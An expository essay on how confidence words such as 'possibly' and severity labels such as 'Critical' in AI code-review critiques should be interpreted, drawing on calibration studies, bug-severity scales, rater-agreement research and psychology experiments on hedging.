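In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer questions from seven datasets, on subjects including mathematics, medicine and law, and add phrases such as "fairly certain" to their answers. For each phrase, the researchers calculated the share of answers containing it that were correct, then tested how well that share predicted accuracy on new questions.

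Predictions based on a word's track record were off by about 8 percentage points on average when the new questions came from the same dataset, and by about 18 points when they came from a different one. The percentages that the models stated themselves were off by about 17 points. So a word's track record is more useful than the model's own number, but only for questions like those used to measure it.

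Even the order of the phrases changed between datasets. The rank correlation averaged 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The validity rates mostly rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy, which suggests that a phrase reflected how hard the questions were more than how doubtful a particular answer was. Few phrases worked as a strong warning either, since only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a reasonably common phrase with a validity rate below 10%.

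Models with higher accuracy used the phrases more consistently. The best in the study were GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, which are now old, so current models may do better. If this inconsistency extends to code review, the share of "likely" critiques that are valid could be very different for device drivers than for web applications.

### Fitting a value to each word

Duan and colleagues propose a method called VOCAL, which uses a model's record of right and wrong answers to give each confidence word a value. It works as follows:

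1. The researchers compile their table of human values, which covers 115 words and phrases with an average of 336 ratings each. "Very likely" has a value of 0.853.
2. They prompt a model to answer questions using phrases from a list, and record which phrases it used and whether the answer was correct.
3. They give each phrase an adjustable value c between 0 and 1. The confidence of an answer, C, is the average of the values of its phrases.
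4. They adjust the values to make the total penalty as small as possible. The penalty for one answer, known as cross-entropy, is −log C if the answer is correct and −log(1 − C) if it is wrong, so a confident mistake costs a lot.
5. They add a smaller penalty when similar phrases get very different values, so that rare phrases can borrow from common ones.

In the simplest case, this procedure recovers the validity rate. Suppose "likely" appears alone in n answers, of which k are correct. The total penalty is

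−k log c − (n − k) log(1 − c)

and it is lowest when c = k/n. If 70 of 100 such answers are right, the fitted value is 0.70. In practice, answers often contain several phrases, which share the credit or blame, and step 5 moves the values further. Duan and colleagues judge similarity by overlapping three-part sequences. If the parts are letters, "likely" is very similar to "unlikely" and not at all similar to "probable", which is the opposite of what anyone would want.

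The table shows some results for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

| Phrase | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses much less confidence with "very likely" than people do. But their fit used only whether answers were correct, so it can't show how GPT-4o would define the phrase. GPT-4o could define "very likely" as 85%, as people do, and still attach it to answers that are often wrong.

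The method shows that human values can be a poor guide to a model's correctness. One way to measure this is to pick a correct and an incorrect answer at random and see how often the correct one has the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figure was 41% with the human values and about 60% with the fitted values.

The individual fitted values are too erratic to use as validity rates. A value of 0 for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o is never right when it uses the word. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, the value was 0.997 for "likely" but 0.008 for "highly likely". "Not completely confident" got 0.003 on the medical questions but 0.760 on the science ones. With only 300 training questions from each dataset, many phrases probably appeared just a few times. The models also chose from a list of phrases in the prompt, and might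 use different words without it.

### What stated confidence follows

Newer models can be badly overconfident too. Khaitan and Ortega (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its stated chance of success averaged 62% for the 87 problems left after an audit, but it settled only nine of them, or 10%. The problems it settled tended to have higher stated chances, so the numbers were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems.

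Part of the gap may arise because the model chooses the problems, and choosing them by their estimated chances favours those where the estimate is too high. An AI reviewer also chooses which faults to report, so its confidence in those faults could be inflated for the same reason.

A model's stated confidence may also reflect whether it will keep its answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, either from 0 to 100 or on a scale of ten labelled classes. Each model later saw its answer again and either committed to it or answered "I don't know". Stated confidence separated the answers the models kept from those they withdrew much better than it separated right answers from wrong ones. The average difference was 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is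 chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Part of this pattern could arise simply because a model withdraws every answer whose confidence falls below some level. Its confidence would then predict withdrawals very well even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran examined the probabilities that four models assigned to the answer options when answering without reasoning first. These probabilities identified correct answers better than stated confidence did. After everything the two measures shared was removed, the remaining part of stated confidence on the labelled scale still predicted commitment (a median of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). So stated confidence seems to include a readiness to commit that has little to do with the evidence.

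The gap between commitment and correctness was about as large in the four reasoning models, though the option probabilities are a weaker measure for them. If AI reviewers work the same way, "likely" may partly mean that the model is ready to post the objection, which the user already knows from seeing it on the screen.

### Hedges that don't reflect doubt

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares how confident a model's wording sounds with the model's internal confidence. Wording is faithful when it matches that internal confidence. A faithful model can still be badly calibrated if it has high confidence in wrong answers and expresses them confidently.

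One study scored each step of a model's written reasoning from 0 to 1 for how decisive it sounded (D) and for the model's internal confidence (C). The faithfulness of a step is 1 − |D − C|. Extra training on long reasoning examples added hesitation and self-questioning to Qwen2.5-7B's text, cutting its average decisiveness on graduate-level questions from 0.96 to 0.58. One measure of internal confidence, based partly on the model's hidden states, barely changed (0.91 before and 0.93 after), so the more hesitant wording did not reflect more doubt. Prompts that asked for more faithful wording made almost no difference in the reasoning models.

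This study scored the models' reasoning, which users of a review tool may never see, rather than the final answers. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure internal confidence. Across the models, decisive wording correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on word-by-word probabilities, but at only 0.10 with one based on whether the model repeats a step when it tries again. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may not have a single internal level of confidence for words to express.

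How a model hedges also depends on the role and audience it is given. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. Depending on the model and the role, hedges ranged from appearing mainly on wrong answers, where they belong, to appearing mainly on right ones. An instruction like "You are a strict senior engineer" might therefore change an AI reviewer's hedges without changing its accuracy.

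Ulmer and colleagues attribute some of models' overconfidence to training on human preferences. In earlier research they review, the systems that score a model's answers during this training scored plain statements higher than statements with words of certainty, and gave hedged statements negative scores. A model trained this way learns to leave out hedges, so a missing hedge in an AI critique is weak evidence that the model was certain.

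### From answers to objections

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models have more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. Models gave some wrong answers close to 0% confidence when they appeared as the user's and up to 60% when they appeared as the model's. The result comes from multiple-choice questions, but it suggests that an AI reviewer could be too sure of its own objection and too doubtful of code that someone else wrote.

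Models don't seem to be well calibrated when they judge other people's texts. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), models decided which abstracts belonged in two literature reviews and stated their confidence, which was a poor guide to whether they were right. The models that found nearly all the relevant papers were often the worst calibrated. Pairing each model with a second model that criticised its decisions helped considerably, which is mildly encouraging for tools that verify objections before posting them.

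Studies of security tools come closer to covering labelled objections. *RuleForge* (2026) describes a system in which an AI judge estimates the probability that a rule for detecting attacks is faulty, and it compares these estimates with how often the judge is right. The estimates are numbers, so they don't show how often an objection with a given confidence word is valid. The scanner in *Agent Audit* (2026) does attach labels. It marks a finding BLOCK if the confidence score is at least 0.92, WARN ("probable issues") from 0.60 and INFO from 0.30. On artificial test cases, 98.5% of its findings were correct, but that figure is for the system as a whole, so users can't tell from it how often a WARN finding is correct.

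Results on real code can be much worse. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), KNighter, an AI-based detector, raised 48 warnings about Linux network drivers, and about 81% were false alarms. This figure also covers all warnings together. Few studies, if any, seem to report how often AI objections are valid for each confidence word. This fits the complaint in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that researchers often rely on the confidence of AI judges without checking it.

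Rates measured on answers are a poor substitute for such figures, because a word's validity rate depends on the mix of valid and invalid cases. For example, an AI reviewer might mark 60% of its valid objections "likely" and 20% of its invalid ones. In a buggy project where 50 of its 100 objections are valid, it would mark 30 valid and 10 invalid ones "likely", so the word's validity rate would be 75%. In a well-tested project where only 10 of the 100 are valid, it would mark 6 valid and 18 invalid ones "likely", and the rate would fall to 25% even though the reviewer used the word in the same way.

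*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help distinguish good answers from bad ones. An AI reviewer that is right 60% of the time and labels every critique "probably" would have the same problem.

Filtering can instead raise the share of objections that are right. If a tool discards most false alarms before posting, even the objections it marks "possibly" may usually be right, whatever probability the model would assign to that word.

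A team can estimate how often its own tool's objections hold up for each confidence word by checking a random sample of objections that use that word. If 6 out of 20 "possibly" objections hold up, the estimate is 30% with a standard error of about 10 points. With 60 out of 200, the standard error falls to about 3 points. The sample has to include objections that programmers would normally skip, because the ones they choose to check are probably more plausible. The team would also need to repeat the count after changing models or moving to a very different codebase.

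## What severity words mean to those who assign and read them

Severity words describe different things on different scales, whereas confidence words all express a probability, even when people disagree about its size. "Critical" can describe the harm a fault would do, how soon someone should fix it, or whether it stops other work. On some scales it also depends on how likely the harm is.

### Harm, urgency and blocked work

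Bug reports for Eclipse, a family of programming tools, use a severity scale that mixes several of these meanings. *Are These Bugs Really “Normal”?* (Saha, Lawall and colleagues, 2015) lists its seven levels. The highest, Blocker, is for bugs that stop development or testing and have no workaround. Next is Critical, which covers crashes, lost data and severe memory leaks. A broken script that holds up testing for an afternoon therefore ranks above a bug that destroys users' data. The remaining levels are Major (a major loss of function), Normal, Minor, Trivial and Enhancement, which is a request for a new feature rather than a fault.

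Urgency depends on how quickly harm grows rather than how large it is. A website's security certificate that expires tonight may need renewing within hours, even if the outage would cost little. An error in a yearly tax calculation could cost far more, yet fixing it could wait for months. The rule for deciding whether to check an objection (check when p × L > c) depends on the size of the loss, L, so a word that expresses only urgency is a poor guide to whether to check.

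### Amazon Q's severity table

Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant from Amazon's cloud business AWS, reviews code for security flaws and other problems. AWS's *Code issue severity in Amazon Q Developer code reviews* explains how the tool's severity levels depend on what an attacker could achieve and how hard the attack would be.

| What is at stake | Attacker needs access to the system | Over the internet, with high effort | Over the internet |
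|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the system or its output | High | Critical | Critical |
| Access to sensitive information | Medium | High | High |
| Crashing or slowing the system | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Loss of an additional safeguard | Info | Low | Low |

Issues that nobody can exploit are rated Info. In every row, an issue is rated one level lower if exploiting it requires access to the system. The last two columns are identical, so the effort an internet attack takes doesn't affect the rating. A user who sees only the word "High" therefore can't tell whether someone with access to the system could take full control of it or anyone on the internet could read sensitive information.

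AWS also defines the levels in words, and the definitions don't quite match the table. In the table, a flaw that lets an attacker take full control via the internet is Critical even if the attack requires high effort. In the definitions, control with "moderate effort" is Critical and control with "high effort" is High. The defined levels also cover urgency, along with harm and ease of attack. According to the definitions, users should address Critical issues immediately and High ones as a near-term priority, while Low issues need no action on their own.

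The severity depends on which detector found the issue, not on the program containing it, so a flaw in a prototype gets the same level as the same kind of flaw in a payment system. AWS leaves it to users to consider how critical the affected resource is.

### Counting the same likelihood twice

A scale that includes ease of attack already contains a probability. Let q be the probability that someone exploits a flaw if it is real, and H the harm of a successful attack. The loss from ignoring a real flaw is then

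L = q × H

and the expected loss from ignoring the objection is p × q × H, where p is still the probability that the objection is right.

Suppose an AI reviewer finds a flaw that could expose customer records, and an exposure would take 100 hours to deal with. An attacker would need access to the system, so an attack is 10% likely, and L, the expected loss if the flaw exists, is 10 hours. The reviewer is 90% sure that the flaw exists, which brings the expected loss to 9 hours.

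In Amazon Q's table, the need for access would lower this flaw from High to Medium. If the AI reviewer adds "An attacker could possibly read customer records", the word "possibly" repeats the 10% that Medium already includes. A reader might take Medium to mean a loss of 10 hours and "possibly" to mean that the objection has a 10% chance of being right. They would then expect to lose only 1 hour and skip a 2-hour check that was worth making. "This flaw is very likely real" would have avoided the problem, because it expresses only p, and the severity word already accounts for q.

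*Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) separates likelihood from harm in a study of false claims about hurricanes and wildfires. Three people rated how believable each claim was and how much harm it could do, assuming its audience already believed it. A scale for security flaws could likewise grade how much harm an attack would do if it succeeded.

### "Normal" and "Important"

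Anthropic has called the top severity level in Claude Code Review both "Normal" and "Important". It defined both as a bug that should be fixed before merging, so the level is a good test of what a name adds to a definition.

The name of a severity level makes no difference to a reader who can see its definition. Other readers will rely on what the word means elsewhere. In Eclipse's bug tracker, "Normal" is the fourth of seven levels and also the default, and about 80% of the fixed bugs that Saha and colleagues counted were labeled "Normal". A programmer used to that system could easily take the word to mean middling severity, or to mean that nobody had set a severity.

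"Important" fits better, but it leaves out the most useful part of the definition, which is that the bug should be fixed before merging. A programmer could agree that a bug is important and still plan to fix it in the next release.

The older name, "normal", also matters to people who write scripts, because it still appears in the machine-readable counts that Anthropic suggests using to block merges automatically. Someone who sees only the counts might ignore "normal" and look for a more serious level, which doesn't exist.

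A severity level also keeps its name when a team redefines it. By default, Claude marks code that breaks the team's written project instructions as a Nit, but a team can tell it to use Important instead. Important then covers both a bug that would break a live service and a departure from house style. A programmer who moves between teams may see no sign that the label's meaning has changed.

### How far people agree

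Even with shared definitions, people often grade the same fault differently. Saha and colleagues recruited ten students with Eclipse experience to grade the severity of 500 bug reports labeled Normal. After half an hour of training in the official definitions, two students independently graded each report. They chose the same level for 33% of the reports. The researchers then merged the top three levels into one class and Minor and Trivial into another, but agreement rose only to 42%.

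Some pairs focused on different aspects of a bug. In one case, an error message appeared on the screen but not in the log file. One student called this severe because people who rely on the log would miss the error, and the other called it Minor because the message was still available. The most common source of disagreement was point of view. A developer may see a crash as a routine mistake that is quick to fix, but a user may have to live with it until the next release.

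All 500 reports originally had the label Normal, so the sample probably contained few obvious disasters or spelling mistakes. Agreement would probably be higher across a full range of bugs.

In *On the unreliability of bug severity data*, Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015) examined duplicate bug reports from three open-source projects. The severity labels differed in about 51% of the groups of duplicates. A manual check found that 95% of the sampled groups described a single problem. Those groups had about three reports each, and one differing label makes a group inconsistent, so two reports picked at random from the same group would differ less than 51% of the time.

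Percentages like these are hard to compare, because raters who mostly use one level will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Weighted kappa adapts this to ordered categories by penalizing disagreements more when the two ratings are further apart. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the total penalty equals what chance alone would produce.

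For example, suppose two raters use three levels equally often and agree on 60% of bugs. Ordinary kappa is 0.40. If the penalty for a disagreement is the number of levels between the two ratings, weighted kappa is 0.55 when all disagreements are one level apart and 0.10 when all are two levels apart.

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) reports a weighted kappa of 0.758 for two reviewers who graded the impact of bugs in machine-learning software. Their scale included concrete criteria, such as ranking a bug that only altered the display below one that affected the information in a model. These criteria may have helped the reviewers agree, though the study didn't compare the scale with a vaguer one.

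The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for security flaws, breaks severity into smaller judgements. An evaluator answers eight questions, such as whether an attack works over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 count as Medium, from 7.0 as High and from 9.0 as Critical.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users score four flaws each. The researchers chose common types of flaw that experts had described as contentious. Participants split about 60 to 40, for every flaw analysed, on whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. They also had to judge whether an attack requires action by a user. When a victim only had to visit an infected page, 58% counted the visit as an action.

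The agreement score also depends on how far apart the answers are on the CVSS list, which can hide a disagreement. For one flaw, about 70% of participants said that the attack came over a network and 30% said that it was local, and the score was 0.33. For another, about 60% chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent", meaning a nearby network. The score was 0.75 because "adjacent" is only one step from "network", while "local" is two.

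Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their flaws again without seeing new information, and the severity level of at least one flaw changed for 68% of them. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed level, 27 up and 24 down. This near-even split suggests noise more than a change of mind about CVSS. The researchers had favoured flaws that people scored inconsistently the first time, so the rate for ordinary flaws is probably lower than 43%.

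Raters may still rely on intuition when they use a formula. One participant admitted to selecting "physical" access arbitrarily to force the score down to Low.

### How consistently models rate severity

Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025), in *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, had GPT-4o check the code of 30 websites against ten usability principles in three separate sessions, rating each result from 0 (no issue) to 4 (catastrophe). Any two sessions gave the same rating about 56% of the time, and weighted kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.67. Judging from the overall mix of ratings, unweighted kappa would be only about 0.4, so many of the disagreements must have been small.

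These figures compare the model with itself. Platt and colleagues note that human experts also disagree about the severity of usability faults, but the study had no expert ratings to compare with the model's. Only 9 of the 885 valid ratings were "catastrophe", so the results provide very little evidence about the level where a mistake would do the most harm.

In another small test, *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had a second AI coder grade the severity of 18 software defects from their descriptions. The second coder matched the original label for 13 of them, with an ordinary kappa of 0.46. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.81, so agreement could be anywhere from about chance level to excellent.

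Yao and colleagues compared models' ratings of false claims with people's. When GPT-5.1 was given examples of human ratings, its kappa with the majority human view was 0.80 for how believable a claim was but only 0.48 for how harmful it would be. The human raters agreed with one another about equally well on both questions, so the gap doesn't seem to come from harm being harder for people to judge. It may be specific to GPT-5.1, though, since Qwen3-32B scored about 0.5 on both. If AI code reviewers resemble GPT-5.1 in this respect, readers have more reason to doubt their severity words than their confidence words.

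### Severity in AI peer review

*What Makes a Good AI Review?* compares human and AI judgements of severity one concern at a time. It covers 48 AI safety papers, half of them accepted by conferences, and four AI review systems in six configurations. A fatal concern threatens the validity of a paper, and a major one is a likely reason to reject it. A moderate concern is a real weakness that usually wouldn't block acceptance, and a minor one is a matter of polish.

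A separate flag marks a concern as decisive. For the human reviews, this depends on whether the area chair, who makes or recommends the final decision, treated the concern as a reason to reject the paper. A separate flag is useful because a serious concern can stop being decisive if the authors answer it or the area chair accepts it as a limitation.

The AI reviewers called far too many concerns decisive. Depending on the configuration, they flagged 10% to 55% of their concerns on accepted papers as decisive, and the study counted these flags as false because the area chairs had found no reason to reject those papers. One AI reviewer running on Claude Opus flagged about half its concerns as decisive whether the paper was accepted (49%) or rejected (52%). It found 68% of the truly decisive problems in rejected papers, so it was worse at ranking problems than at finding them. Across all configurations,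 only 17% to 36% of decisive flags on rejected papers matched something the area chair had treated as decisive.

Reading only the top of the list makes this worse. Of the three most severe concerns that the same AI reviewer raised on each accepted paper, 91% were falsely flagged as decisive.

Changing the model had no consistent effect. Replacing Claude Opus with GPT-4o lowered that reviewer's false decisive rate from 49% to 25% but raised another reviewer's from 36% to 55%. Users therefore can't assume that a tool's severity judgements will stay the same when its maker switches models.

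In a sample of 219 pairs of matching human and AI concerns, the AI severity was the same in 38% of cases, lower in 44% and higher in 17%. An AI reviewer can apparently understate a concern it shares with human reviewers while raising too many alarms overall. Some of the lower ratings may be correct, because the human reviewers assigned their severities before the authors replied, whereas the AI reviewers read the final versions of accepted papers, in which the authors had already fixed some faults.

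Most of these AI severity levels are interpretations, because only one of the four systems labels its concerns with words like "critical" and "major". The study used another AI process to infer from the text how severe each concern was and whether it was meant to be decisive. The reviewer with the 49% rate has a section headed "Potential reasons for rejection", and the process treated anything in that section as meant to be decisive. The high rate may therefore be partly due to the template, which asks for such reasons even when a paper is good. But an author who reads that heading might well make the same inference. The study also reports a kappa of 0.946 for whether severities match, but this measures agreement between two runs of the same AI auditor, not between people.

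### What readers take from a severity word

Assigning a severity word is a different task from reading one, and *Prioritising GitHub Priority Labels* (2024) comes closer to testing the second. Its three authors took labels that software projects attach to reported issues and sorted them into priority levels by name alone. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.68. Most disagreements involved medium and low priority, but only one of the three placed "big-bug" and "daily blocker" in the high group.

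Tian and colleagues emailed about 500 developers to ask how they use the severity field in bug reports. The 21 who replied may not be typical, but 67% of them said the field helped them decide which bugs to work on first, and only 29% said it helped them assess a bug's impact. These answers suggest that many readers treat severity as priority. If a reviewer writes "critical" to describe the damage, the programmer may take it to mean that the fix is urgent.

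Neither study measured how large a loss readers infer from "critical", "major" or "minor". Sorting the words into levels can't show this, because two people who both rank "critical" highest may have very different amounts of damage in mind.

### Why a severity level doesn't give L

An ordered scale shows which level is worse but not by how much. Suppose one objection is "possibly" right and Critical, and another is "probably" right and High. The reader takes the confidence words to mean 20% and 70%. Here are two ways to attach losses to the levels:

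| Loss if Critical | Loss if High | Expected loss, "possibly" and Critical | Expected loss, "probably" and High | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 50 hours | 20 hours | 35 hours | High |
| 1,000 hours | 50 hours | 200 hours | 35 hours | Critical |

Both rows respect the order of the scale but lead to opposite decisions. The order alone is enough to decide only in easier cases, such as when two objections are equally likely to be right and take equal effort to check. The more severe one should then come first, however large the gap between the levels.

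A flaw with a CVSS score of 8 doesn't necessarily do twice the damage of one that scores 4, although the scores look more like measurements than severity words do. Wunder and colleagues cite earlier criticism that the CVSS formula has no empirical or theoretical justification. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says that the system measures severity and shouldn't be used to measure risk, and that people ranking threats should also consider factors such as monetary losses.

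A reader only needs to know whether L is greater than c / p. A severity level could settle this if its definition included a range of losses, such as "more than two days' work to fix". The scales of Eclipse, CVSS, Amazon Q and Claude Code Review don't give such ranges, so readers have to estimate the loss from what they know of their own systems. An AI reviewer often can't do this for them, because the same bug might take up an evening for a hobbyist and a week for a hospital.

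## How the seriousness of a fault changes the reading of a hedge

People often read the same confidence word as a higher probability when the event it describes is worse, which psychologists call the severity effect. A programmer might take "possibly" to mean 50% when the fault would misalign a button and 60% when it would delete customer records. The rule for deciding whether to check an objection (check when p × L > c) treats the probability that the objection is right (p) and the loss at stake (L) as separate estimates, but readers don't always keep them separate.

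A reader who takes a hedge to mean a higher probability because the fault is serious counts the damage twice. If a fault would waste 10 hours and the AI reviewer's hedge meant a 50% chance, the expected loss is 5 hours. Reading the hedge as 60% because the fault is serious raises the expected loss to 6 hours, even though the 10 hours already account for the seriousness.

Psychologists have studied how the seriousness of an event changes the way people read a hedge about it, using illnesses, weather and environmental risks, but apparently not AI critiques. Early experiments found effects in opposite directions, probably because serious events also tend to be rare.

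### Warts, ulcers and cancer

*Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) reports that people read a probability word differently depending on how severe the event is and how common they think it is. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes one of the experiments, in which people judged what probability a doctor had in mind when using the same phrase, such as "slight chance", for conditions including warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. At first they gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions, presumably because they assumed that serious illnesses are rarer.

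When Weber and Hilton then told people that the conditions were equally common, the probabilities they read into the words rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening conditions. The researchers suggested that a severe event draws attention to higher probabilities, a "worry effect". They also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor base rate explained.

Serious software faults are usually rarer than trivial ones, so a programmer might read "possibly" as a lower probability next to "Critical" than next to "Nit", even if severity by itself leads readers to infer a higher one.

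### A hurricane and some snow

Patt and Schrag found the opposite of a severity effect. They gave each of 152 science students at Boston University one of four short surveys. In two of the surveys, the student played a television forecaster who believed an event had a 10% chance and chose one of seven phrases to describe it, from "extremely unlikely" to "virtually certain". In the other two, the student played a viewer who heard "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a range of probabilities. The event was either a powerful hurricane hitting land near Boston or a few snow flurries in early September.

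The forecasters tended to choose stronger words for the hurricane than for the snow, though the chance was 10% in both cases. The viewers, though, most often put the chance at 1% to 10% for the hurricane and 10% to 33% for the snow. Patt and Schrag conclude that speakers exaggerate the chance of a disaster, and that listeners expect this and discount what they hear.

If speakers choose stronger probability words for more serious events and listeners discount those words equally, the message gets through. Listeners misjudge the risk when the speaker uses words on a fixed scale but they still discount them. In Patt and Schrag's invented example, a hurricane has a 10% chance of doing $10 million of damage, so the expected loss is $1 million. Viewers who take the chance to be 5% underestimate that loss by $500,000. They also overestimate the chance of snow, at 15% instead of 10%, but snow would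 do only $10,000 of damage, so this error adds just $500 and doesn't offset the first.

The experiment has a serious confound, because a hurricane and a snow flurry differ in base rate as well as severity. Students who thought a devastating hurricane near Boston was rarer than early snow would have given the hurricane a lower number regardless of the damage. Snow in early September would be very unusual there too, but the survey didn't ask how common the students thought either event was.

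The wording may also have contributed. "Unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" contains two grades, and the viewers' two most common answers were the official ranges for those grades on the scale that Patt and Schrag were testing. The viewers may have disagreed more about which grade to believe than about what each grade meant.

### One event with two outcomes

Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, avoided the confound by changing only the consequences of an event and keeping the event itself fixed. People gave higher readings when the consequences were worse, and the base rate can't explain this difference. High cliffs on an island, for example, would make a storm less harmful to the islanders but no less common. The finding makes base rates a likely explanation for Patt and Schrag's result, and it is better evidence for a severity effect than any comparison between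 different events.

The same design would work for AI critiques. A researcher could show programmers the objection "This possibly drops the last record" and tell half of them that the file is a music playlist and the other half that it is a list of drug doses. The bug would be equally likely in both files but more harmful in the list of drug doses.

### Hedges as tact

One explanation of the severity effect is based on politeness. People try to protect their own and other people's "face", or public self-image. Criticism threatens face, so speakers soften it, often with words that usually express doubt. Someone who says "you're possibly wrong here" may be quite sure. A listener who takes the hedge as tact rather than doubt is making a politeness reading, and will usually infer a higher probability that the criticism is correct.

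Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, tested this with 112 students at Leeds University Business School. The students read statements such as "Eileen tells you: You have probably made a big mistake" and rated how well each of ten probabilities, from 10% to 100%, matched what the speaker might have had in mind. Four statements were neutral, such as a forecast of a snowstorm in Scotland. Two were criticisms, and two were impositions, such as having to drive someone to the airport. The table gives the average best-fitting probability.

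| Word | Neutral statements | Criticisms and impositions |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly | 58% | 70% |
| Probably | 67% | 80% |

The 12-point rise for "possibly" could be relevant to labelled objections, because "You have possibly made a big mistake" is close to what an AI reviewer tells a programmer. But Bonnefon and Villejoubert had expected a larger rise. If people treated the hedge as pure politeness, the best-fitting probability should have been close to 100%. It was 70%, so the word still seems to convey some doubt.

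The comparison is also confounded by other differences between the statements. Bonnefon and Villejoubert point out that every criticism and imposition began with "You" or "Your", and none of the neutral statements did. The neutral statements were also all forecasts, whereas someone who comments on your bad breath (the other criticism) has presumably smelled it. Some of the difference may therefore reflect what the speaker could know. An AI reviewer that has run a failing test has similarly direct evidence of a fault, while one that has only glanced at a fragment of code is closer to making a forecast.

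Listeners can overestimate the probability that a hedged statement is true if they mistake real doubt for tact, and underestimate it if they mistake tact for doubt. Bonnefon and Villejoubert give the example of a boss whose subordinates hedge every correction out of respect. The boss concludes that they aren't sure and goes on believing the error.

### Possible deafness and possible insomnia

Bonnefon and Villejoubert's *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006) then applied the idea to severity. Worse news threatens face more, so it should lead more people to interpret a hedge as tact. In the study, 810 people in France imagined that their family doctor had told them they would "possibly" suffer from deafness soon, and likewise from insomnia. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so base rates should not explain a difference in the ratings. Participants rated each probability from 10%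 to 100%, as before. They then chose whether the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or to announce the news tactfully.

| Condition | Heard doubt | Their average reading | Heard tact | Their average reading | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 83% | 57% | 17% | 71% | 59% |
| Deafness | 40% | 55% | 60% | 74% | 67% |

The overall averages are mixtures of the two groups:

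Insomnia: 0.83 × 0.57 + 0.17 × 0.71 ≈ 0.59

Deafness: 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.74 ≈ 0.66

(The published figure of 67% differs because of rounding.) To find where the difference comes from, suppose that people had read "possible deafness" just as they read "possible insomnia", at 57% if they heard doubt and 71% if they heard tact, but that 60% of them still heard tact. The average would be

0.40 × 0.57 + 0.60 × 0.71 ≈ 0.65

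So about 6 of the 7 points in this calculation come from the number of people who read the hedge as tact, and about 1 point comes from people reading the word differently within each group.

The published counts also show how individuals' interpretations changed. Of the 810 participants, 374 took the hedge as doubt for insomnia but as tact for deafness, and only 29 did the reverse. Another 112 took it as tact both times. The remaining 295 took it as doubt both times, and their average readings were almost the same for insomnia (57%) and deafness (56%). The politeness account predicts this, since severity should not affect people who never take the hedge as tact.

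This is good evidence that the two judgements are correlated, but it doesn't show which causes which. Participants gave their numbers first and explained the doctor's wording afterwards. Someone who had just matched "possibly" to 80% might well choose tact as the explanation, because a doctor that sure of the outcome can't have been expressing much doubt. The question also had no option for other motives, such as wanting the patient to take the risk seriously.

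The overall effect was small, at 8 points, or 0.23 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If a check takes 1 hour, raising the probability that the fault is real from 59% to 67% lowers the loss that would justify the check from about 1 hour 42 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes, which would change few decisions. The standard deviation was about 33 points, so interpretations varied much more between readers than between the illnesses the doctor mentioned.

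The study tested only the word "possibly". Bonnefon and Villejoubert suspect that "probable" sounds less like tact, which would make the effect smaller for that word. They excluded 16 people who didn't say which illness was worse news, and 131 who thought insomnia was worse. If politeness explains the effect, it should be reversed in those 131, so their answers would have been a useful extra test.

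### Leaning towards the cheaper mistake

The rival explanation, asymmetric loss, depends on the consequences of misreading a hedge rather than on the speaker's politeness. When a vague word leaves readers unsure which probability the speaker meant, they lean towards the error that would do less harm. A patient who underestimates a risk of cancer may skip a test that would have saved their life, whereas one who overestimates it has a needless appointment.

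Suppose a reader thinks "possibly" could mean any probability from 20% to 80%, all equally plausible. If each point of underestimation does harm a and each point of overestimation does harm b, the reading with the lowest expected harm has a share a / (a + b) of the plausible values below it. If the two errors are equally harmful, that reading is the midpoint, 50%. If underestimation is three times as harmful, three quarters of the values lie below the reading, which puts it at 65%.

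On this account, severity should affect how readers interpret vaguer words more than precise ones. If the reader thought a word could only mean 60% to 80%, the same threefold penalty would move the reading from 70% to 75%, or 5 points instead of 15.

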